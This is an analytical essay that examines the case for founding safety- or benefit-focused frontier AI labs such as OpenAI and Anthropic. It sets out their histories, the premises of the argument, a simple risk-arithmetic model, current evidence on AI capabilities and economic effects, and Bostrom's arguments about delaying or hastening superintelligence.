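# Transformative AI as a reason to build labs that put benefit first: the argument and its main objections

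## What transformative AI means and how the first mission-led labs began

A mission-led lab trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and was founded with the stated purpose of making AI safe or broadly beneficial. Two examples are OpenAI, founded in 2015 and best known for ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Their founders and some of their funders reasoned roughly that AI may be the most transformative technology people ever make, and that somebody will build it even if one group abstains. They concluded that a well-resourced lab that aims at broad benefit can change how AI turns out.

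This argument is counterfactual because it depends on comparing the world with the lab to the world as it would have gone without it, and critics think the lab makes things worse. They worry about acceleration, meaning that one more lab causes dangerous capabilities to arrive sooner, when researchers have done less safety work. They also worry about race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to spend less time or effort on safety to avoid falling behind. Many would prefer capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable AI.

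### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The word "transformative" entered this debate through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker, roughly defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky wanted a term that described AI by its effect on the world, however it works internally.

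That leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version. Any one of these would count:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
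- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

*Transformative AI*, a wiki page for AI researchers by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, says that "transformative" refers to an AI's effects on the economy, state power, international security and so on, while "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" refer to its capabilities. An AGI could perform any intellectual task that a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularised the word "superintelligence", used the term to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest.

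The contrast fits Karnofsky's rough definition, but it is a bit too neat for his detailed one, which depends heavily on what systems *could* do. A general intelligence that its makers never used would pass the detailed definition's test about jobs and wages without transforming anything. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

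More importantly, an AI system could be transformative without being AGI, let alone superintelligence. It might be hopeless at most things people do, but able to read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky chose the broader term partly because, he argued, there are many paths to a transformation of that size, and not all of them require machines to replicate most of what a human brain does. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, as a forerunner of this idea because he was already discussing very capable machines in purely economic terms in 1965.

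Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the definition requires. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had got them used to something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than those produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions.

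The definition doesn't require the transition to be good, and Karnofsky's examples include surveillance and autonomous weapons. Expecting transformative AI is therefore a reason to care a great deal about what happens, but not by itself a reason to build the technology.

In 2016, when the first of these labs were starting, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, though he also said that developments of this kind are nearly impossible to forecast. He gave surveys of experts limited weight because he thought most of the answers were off the cuff. He relied more on long technical conversations, chiefly with three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, but warned that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which suggests that funders and future founders formed their views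 within a small circle.

People at the labs more often talk about AGI, and in equally large terms. An early OpenAI "About" page described AGI as "the most significant technology", and Google DeepMind says AI could be among the most important and beneficial inventions ever.

### What a frontier lab does and why it costs so much

A frontier lab is any organisation, with or without a mission, that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its engineers design a large network of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on huge amounts of data until the network does well at its task. The engineers do not write out the rules the model follows. Some staff do capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Others work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. Misalignment is a system's failure to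 do so.

Computing power is a leading lab's main expense. Training a leading model ties up very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and serving it to customers requires additional chips. Labs also pay to license text and to have experts write and grade examples. The few people who know how to do all this are expensive too, because every rival wants to hire them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the prospectus Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

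Hardly anyone in 2010 foresaw sums like these, but the need for a rich backer appeared early and shaped the first deal in this history.

### DeepMind and the sale to Google

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Its co-founders included Demis Hassabis, who has led it ever since, and Mustafa Suleyman. In January 2014 Google bought it for a reported £400 million and, as part of the deal, agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology.

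The board seems to have mattered to the sellers. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind took it partly because Google had promised the board. He added that he had not known the details of the negotiations. If he is right, DeepMind's leaders accepted less money partly to have a say over how Google would use their work.

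It is hard to tell what they got for it. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board had met and was "progressing very well", and that its main purpose at that point was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not say who sat on it or what they discussed. Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board concerned with the long term should above all do its work well. He may be right, but outsiders could not check whether the promise had any force.

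Google certainly supplied money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, credits Google's cash with freeing DeepMind's scientists to do long-range research without worrying much about revenue. It also describes the arrangement as uneasy. Hassabis and Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go, but Google kept it.

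### OpenAI and the email of May 2015

A safety-minded lab inside Google did not reassure some people in Silicon Valley. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), sent an email to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the full text.

Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He then asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thought they could recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field. Some sort of nonprofit would hold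 the technology on the world's behalf, and the people working on it would get start-up-like pay if it succeeded. The project would comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

The email already contains most of the case for mission-led labs in brief, but it lacks any reason why someone other than Google would do better. Later messages partly fill that gap. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that the project should build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that seemed safest to him. In September 2017 two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that they all feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". So the founders originally worried at least as much about who would control the technology as about whether it would do what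 its makers intended.

In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit, Altman said OpenAI's planned bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk replied that a better structure would probably be an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that aimed to develop AI for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director and Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors including Musk, Altman, Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business together committed $1 billion. The founders encouraged their researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world.

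The announcement doesn't mention Google or regulation. The founders assumed, without arguing for it, that AI was unstoppable, and wrote about "when" human-level AI would come within reach, not whether it would. They found the possible benefits of such AI, and the damage it might do "if built or used incorrectly", equally hard to imagine. When it came, they wrote, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest. The word "leading" is important because it commits a charity to keeping up with Google.

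In their original announcement, OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) copied the text for the Future of Life Institute that day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* has the same wording. On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends at "as possible", without "safely".

At the time, none of this looked urgent or especially expensive. MIT Technology Review's reporter, who had spent that week at the field's main conference, thought that even toddler-level intelligence would probably require much more than existing methods. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their $1 billion in the next few years, and in February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that progress depended on ideas from top people and that big computer clusters were helpful but less important.

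By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. Researchers could now run a single experiment on hundreds of chips, and he estimated that the smallest cluster with which a lab could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. University labs had once been able to keep up with Google but no longer could, and neither could a nonprofit with a small budget. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, and he guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are now about eighty times that figure, although long-term contracts are not directly comparable to a one-off hardware bill. OpenAI's leaders concluded that donations would not cover the expense, and in 2019 they set up a for-profit company within the nonprofit.

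### The group that left to found Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, previously vice-president of safety and policy, became president. The others were Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. They made the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests.

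The usual account, repeated in an investor's profile, Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, is that the group left over differences about OpenAI's direction on AI safety. Musk gives a more personal reason. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told the editor of *The Economist* that they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Musk is not a neutral witness, because he left OpenAI before the group did, has sued Altman, and owns a competing lab. The two accounts are compatible, because people who doubt that a lab will handle safety well often doubt the person running it.

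Anthropic's founders reasoned about OpenAI much as OpenAI's founders had reasoned about Google. Both groups thought that if others were going to build this technology anyway, it was better to have a more careful group at the front as well. Musk now says that he backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, but that doing so sped up the race he had hoped to slow, and that Anthropic's split from OpenAI sped it up further.

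As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest AI developers in the world, alongside Google. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, five months before its shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, judged in October that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, at least for now.

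## The argument for building, premise by premise

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both went from "somebody is going to build this" to "so we should build it too". That is a bigger step than it sounds. Spelled out, the argument has seven premises:

1. AI may be the most transformative technology people ever create.
2. Somebody will probably build it whether or not this lab exists.
3. How it turns out depends partly on who builds it.
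4. A well-funded lab at the frontier can influence the outcome in ways that outsiders cannot.
5. That influence does more good than the lab's added speed and competition do harm.
6. The lab will keep its priority on benefit.
7. The lab is entitled to take the risk.

High stakes alone are not a reason to build AI. In 2026 the founders of Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", which could equally be a reason not to build it. The argument for building also depends on the belief that others will build it anyway. Without that belief, the founders would be creating a danger in order to manage it.

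The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of developing it. The only viable justification, in his view, is that someone else may develop it instead. He adds that people can misuse this reasoning, for example by saying that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action".

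It also has to matter who builds transformative AI. If every lab would build much the same system and use it in much the same way, replacing one lab with another would achieve nothing. A lab might make a difference by taking more care over safety or by using the resulting power better. There also has to be a reason to start a lab in particular, since people who worry about AI can work in universities, governments and charities without adding a competitor.

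Even a lab with a lot of influence could leave the world worse off if it made its rivals hurry. The argument therefore needs a separate premise that the good outweighs the harm, and most of the dispute between defenders and critics is about that premise.

### What founders usually leave unstated

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith summarize the case in one sentence. They call the company's position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. A sympathetic reader can find the first five premises in that sentence, but no reason to think that a lab which cares about safety at its founding will still do so years later, or that the people who run it are entitled to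 make such a bet for everyone else.

When founders mention their future priorities, they tend to describe themselves as they are now. OpenAI wrote on its early "About" page that its 60 full-time researchers and engineers were dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain which arise along the way". That may have been true, but the argument depends on a prediction about what the organisation will do much later, with different staff and far more money at stake.

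Anthropic's own origin is a reason to doubt such predictions. Citing several former employees, Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they did not trust its leaders on safety. Either they were right, and the first big American lab with a charitable mission had strayed from that mission within about five years, or they were wrong and founded a competitor because of a mistaken judgement.

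Founders can also write the commitment into a company's legal form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This is a weaker duty than putting benefit first, because a director could weigh all three honestly and still side with the shareholders.

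The claim that a lab is entitled to take the risk is even harder to find in founders' writing, and neither OpenAI in 2015 nor Anthropic in 2023 argued for it. Unlike the other premises, it is a moral claim, so a person could accept every forecast in the argument and still reject the conclusion. Carlsmith comes close to doing so. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he also puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to expose every living person to such a risk.

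Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at length about the risks to shareholders and said little about those to everyone else. Chakravorti would like AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. Nolan points out that Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Still, investors can decide whether to buy the shares, and most of the people who bear the risk have no comparable choice.

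### OpenAI's version and Anthropic's version

When OpenAI launched in 2015, most AI research took place at companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, or at universities with close commercial ties. Fortune (2015) noted that these researchers often published their work but that commercial interests ultimately guided it, and that this apparently concerned OpenAI's founders. They responded by removing the commercial interest from their own lab. OpenAI wrote that because its research was "free from financial obligations", its staff could "better focus on a positive human impact". The founders thought AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and wanted to spread it widely, which helps explain their policy of openness.

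On this version, the danger comes from builders with the wrong motives and from too much power in too few hands. A nonprofit that gives its work away is a sensible answer to both, but it fits less well with the ambition to lead. OpenAI later explained that being at the forefront would let it "influence the conditions under which AGI is created". However, a lab that publishes its methods also helps its rivals catch up, including any its founders fear. The staff foresaw part of the problem and expected eventually to set up formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, though the more they used those processes, the less widely they would share the technology.

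The 2015 announcement does not mention that a new lab might make other labs go faster. That possibility is central to *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's 2023 essay on its strategy. The essay treats the danger as mostly technical. Anthropic wrote that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It compared people supervising systems much more capable than themselves to chess novices, who have a very hard time spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, even though a grandmaster can easily spot theirs.

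Anthropic justified being at the frontier by arguing that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, partly because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Using a rival's model as a customer would not be enough, because some of the research involves retraining a model or studying its internal workings. So the most careful researchers need an organisation that can train large models and puts safety first.

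Anthropic admitted that this leads to "a difficult trade-off". Research meant to improve safety might hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but "excessive caution" might leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only with systems far behind the frontier, which would dramatically slow research the company considers vital. Anthropic did not estimate the size of either harm, but it described two ways of limiting the risk of hastening dangerous technology. It generally does not publish its capabilities research, a policy close to the reverse of OpenAI's original one. And after training an early Claude model in spring 2022, it chose to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public.

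Anthropic was also more candid about inevitability. It said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that it had to plan for what it expected to happen. Because it trains frontier models, Anthropic is one of the causes of the outcome it expects, so it cannot treat that outcome as entirely outside its control, though it is hard to say how large a cause it is.

The two versions differ most over money. OpenAI's founders thought financial obligations would distract a lab from doing good. Askell and Carlsmith describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI's leaders found within two years that a charity could not easily pay for the computers it needed, so Anthropic's founders had good grounds for planning to earn money. But a lab that needs sales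 to have influence always has a reason to release products, and its outside supporters have to trust that it would give up revenue when safety required it.

### Mattering, founding, funding and joining

People often treat the argument as if it had a single conclusion. It has at least four, and they need different evidence.

It is fairly easy to show that a mission-led lab *can matter*. This follows if AI is transformative, who builds it makes a difference, and a frontier lab has unusual influence. But a lab can also matter by doing harm. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

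To show that the lab was *worth founding*, its defenders have to compare it with what would have happened otherwise, including what the founders would have done. Anthropic's founders could have stayed at OpenAI and argued from the inside, or gone to work for a government. Carlsmith tries a similar comparison for the present day, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He warns in a footnote that anyone who tries this has to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. This weakens the comparison quite a bit, since some of them would presumably be making other labs safer.

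Whether a lab is *worth funding* depends on what the extra money would change. Mowshowitz calculated in October 2026, before the share sale, that Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand, most of what it had raised. A charitable foundation could think very highly of Anthropic and still see no point in giving it money. Conversely, a funder who thinks a lab should never have started might pay for a say in how it behaves, and Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI did come with a seat on the board.

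Whether a lab is *worth joining* depends mainly on the job and the person. Carlsmith grants that, as a first approximation, someone who joins an institution should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so working for a harmful lab will usually be harmful. But an individual's work there can still do good. He knows people who work on safety at organisations he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be doing net harm, and he thinks they are right to be there. So he doesn't treat Anthropic's overall effect on the world as decisive. Someone might also admire the lab but do more good elsewhere, especially if, as he worries, Anthropic is already absorbing too much of the field's talent.

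One reader objected that Carlsmith's post amounted to "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and ignored an obvious alternative, working for an international treaty to restrain all the labs. This objection is about the best use of one person's career, so it would have some force even if Anthropic's founders had been right to start the company.

Outsiders who mix up these conclusions may see thoughtful people joining a lab and infer that the lab must be good for the world. Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that people would not read more endorsement into his move than he intended.

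### A simple test

A little arithmetic helps with the question of whether a lab is worth founding. Let "catastrophe" mean something from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Then:

- *p* is the risk of catastrophe if nobody founds the lab;
- *q* is the risk if the lab exists and comes to lead the field;
- *w* is the chance that it comes to lead;
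- *d* is the risk that the lab adds if it does not lead, for example by making the eventual leader hurry.

With the lab, the overall risk is *wq* + (1 − *w*)(*p* + *d*). This is lower than *p* only if

*w*(*p* − *q*) > (1 − *w*)*d*.

The left-hand side is the reduction in risk if the lab leads, multiplied by the chance that it does. The right-hand side is the extra risk if the lab doesn't lead, multiplied by the chance that it doesn't.

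Suppose the risk is 20% without the lab and 12% with the lab in the lead. Suppose also that the lab has a one-in-four chance of leading and adds 2 percentage points of risk if it doesn't. The total risk with the lab is then 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 22% = 19.5%, half a percentage point lower than without it. The table shows the result under other assumptions. All the figures are invented, only to show how the result depends on the assumptions.

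| Invented case | *p* | *q* | *w* | *d* (points) | Risk with the lab | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 12% | 0.25 | 2 | 19.5% | −0.5 |
| The lab speeds up its rivals more | 20% | 12% | 0.25 | 3 | 20.25% | +0.25 |
| The lab is less safe than it hoped | 20% | 15% | 0.25 | 2 | 20.25% | +0.25 |
| There is only an even chance that anyone else builds the technology | 10% | 12% | 0.25 | 2 | 12% | +2 |
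| The lab makes its rivals safer even when it trails | 20% | 12% | 0.25 | −1 | 17.25% | −2.75 |

In the first three cases the lab is much safer than its competitors, but in two of them it still does harm. If the other starting figures stay fixed, the gain disappears once *d* exceeds about 2.7 points, once *q* exceeds 14%, or once the chance of leading falls below 20%. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely. Carlsmith, who studied the subject professionally for years, says only that the risk is in double digits. So well-informed people who agree that a lab would be more careful than its rivals can still reasonably disagree about whether founding it helps.

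The fourth case shows how much the argument depends on other people building the technology anyway. If there is a fair chance they won't, the risk may be lower without the lab than with even a careful lab in charge.

It is also easy to set *q* too low. *q* should be the risk after the lab has done whatever it took to get into the lead, including any racing, and should reflect how the lab behaves by then rather than what its founders intended. The calculation also simplifies whom the lab would displace. If the lab would mostly overtake other careful labs while the reckless ones carried on as before, using the average risk for *p* overstates the lab's benefit.

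How large the difference between *p* and *q* could be depends on how hard the technical problem is, and Anthropic described three broad possibilities. If existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, the risk of catastrophe is low and a careful lab can reduce it only a little. If the problem is hard but solvable, care and research could make a large difference. If it is essentially unsolvable, no lab can build such systems safely, and Anthropic said its role would then be to gather the evidence and warn the world so that it could stop building them.

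In an online discussion of Anthropic's essay, a member of its staff said that views inside the company averaged out to roughly equal weight on each possibility, and that anyone who believed the worst one had roughly a 33% chance should find that "absolutely terrifying". Another participant objected that the possibilities call for conflicting actions, because training ever larger models is fine if alignment is easy but very risky if it is nearly impossible. The objection applies to optimists as well as pessimists, since a lab has to choose one pace before it knows how hard alignment is.

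Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". In the first row of the table, founding the lab is the right choice by this test, but humanity still faces an almost one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

The calculation leaves out benefits. A lab that left the risk unchanged at 20% might still be worth founding if it brought cures for diseases sooner or shared the gains more fairly. This is a serious omission for OpenAI's version of the argument, which was largely about who would get the benefits.

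The basic test also gives a lab no credit for influencing others without leading, although *d* can be negative, as in the last row. Defenders of Anthropic rely heavily on this possibility. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safer because one of them has shown that a careful lab can succeed commercially. Safety research that rivals adopt would have a similar effect. The Anthropic employee in the online discussion gave a made-up example of research that raised the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%, and such research could help whichever lab was ahead. If effects like these outweigh the pressure the lab puts on its competitors, the lab reduces risk even if it never leads.

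The test also leaves out timing. It treats leadership as something a lab either gets or doesn't, but labs overtake one another, and this year's leader may be behind when systems become capable of causing a catastrophe. The timing of any acceleration matters too. Losing a year early on, when models are weak, may set safety researchers back less than losing a year near the end, when they have systems that show the problems they most need to study.

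## Does the size of the stakes favour building?

When OpenAI started in 2015, the idea that AI might be the most transformative technology people ever make was largely a guess. There is now plenty of evidence to test it against. AI systems have improved very fast, while the economy has changed much less.

### What AI systems can now do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then works out the task length, measured by how long those people take, at which a model fails half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

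In mathematics, AI has solved problems that no person had solved, so there is no human time to compare with. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

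AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR examined internal evidence from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably explains most of the increase. If AI systems could do all of that research, a stage known as recursive self-improvement, progress might accelerate much further.

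Outsiders have to take a lot of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would stop extra AI labour from helping, but that the shortage could still slow progress later.

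### Why the economy may take decades to follow

The best-known sceptics accept that AI is transformative. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. Many readers took "normal" to mean "minor", so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it didn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, which meets Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI.

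Narayanan disputes the speed of the change. Better models come first, then useful products, then early users, and finally organisations rebuild their work around the technology. He thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. They took 40 years to realise that they could put power wherever they needed it, and to lay out the whole factory around the assembly line.

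Narayanan also thinks that people who struggle to use AI at work may know something its developers don't. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a company can safely hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

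Measurements of progress are also weighted towards work that a computer can mark. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the recent acceleration is mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. METR tried some tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research.

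Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so a model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable.

In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great human feats of scientific invention. By November that was very hard to maintain about mathematics. His argument about institutions holds up much better, because a mathematical proof doesn't shorten a clinical trial, and he points out that trials often take 10 to 15 years.

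The economic figures so far support his view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He reached that figure by multiplying the share of tasks he expected firms to find worth giving to AI, roughly 5%, by the average saving on each task.

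That forecast was made in 2024, and agents that can do a day's software work on their own are a good reason to raise the 5%. One year's productivity figure doesn't settle much either, because many other things affect it. But it is evidence against the expectation that the economy would change as fast as the models improved.

So the founders' first premise looks sound, but the timing is very uncertain. If Narayanan is right, no single milestone in a lab determines who gets the benefits, because that depends on what millions of users, firms and regulators do afterwards. This would leave more time to correct mistakes and give any one lab less control over the outcome.

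### Importance multiplies harm as well as good

Even if AI is as important as the founders believe, that doesn't show whether their lab would reduce the risk or increase it. The earlier test weighed the risk a lab might remove against the risk it might add. Higher stakes multiply both by the same amount, so the result of the comparison doesn't change. If AI matters ten times as much as people thought, a lab does ten times as much good if it reduces the risk and ten times as much harm if it increases it.

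The size of the stakes does matter for other decisions. Someone choosing between AI and malaria as a cause should care how important AI is, and so should someone deciding how hard to investigate whether a new lab would help. The founders of a lab that might contribute to human extinction need much better evidence than someone opening a restaurant, who can reasonably go ahead on a hunch.

The founders need a reason that favours building advanced AI in particular, because its importance alone does not show that they should build it. One possible reason is that every year without advanced AI is itself harmful.

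### Delay and future generations

Long before there were any mission-led labs, Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many potential lives are lost by delay in becoming a civilisation advanced enough to settle our supercluster of galaxies. Even on his most cautious assumptions, with ten billion people living around each of ten trillion stars, each second of delay means that more than ten trillion people who could have lived never do.

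Bostrom concluded that making a flourishing civilisation more likely matters more than starting it sooner, even though the stakes seem an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for one billion years, it would lose 1% of that time by starting ten million years late. Waiting ten million years would therefore be worthwhile if it made the civilisation's existence one percentage point more likely.

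Nobody can delay technology for nearly that long. So for someone who counts all future lives equally, even a tiny change in existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from) matters more than any realistic change in how fast technology develops. Bostrom wrote that reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". By this standard, a lab that brought superintelligence forward by a decade would achieve almost nothing, and would do serious harm if it raised the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point.

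People who care about future generations can still have a reason to hurry if other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, could end civilisation while they wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a figure invented for illustration, waiting another year would be worthwhile as long as the extra safety work lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

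Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch sooner rather than reduce the risk to everyone else. A lab that hopes to help mainly by sharing its safety research should take this possibility seriously.

### Delay and people alive today

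Most people care much more about people already alive than about trillions who might never exist. Philosophers call a moral view "person-affecting" if it counts only what happens to existing people, or to people who will exist anyway. Bostrom noticed in 2003 that speed matters more on such a view, and he has now worked out the details.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the fact that roughly 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. On this view, launching it is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette.

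His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of one in three. The calculation also gives the wrong result in an easy case. A plan certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would accept it.

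The simple model also compares only launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore adds that option and assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows the optimal waiting times under his formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
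|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

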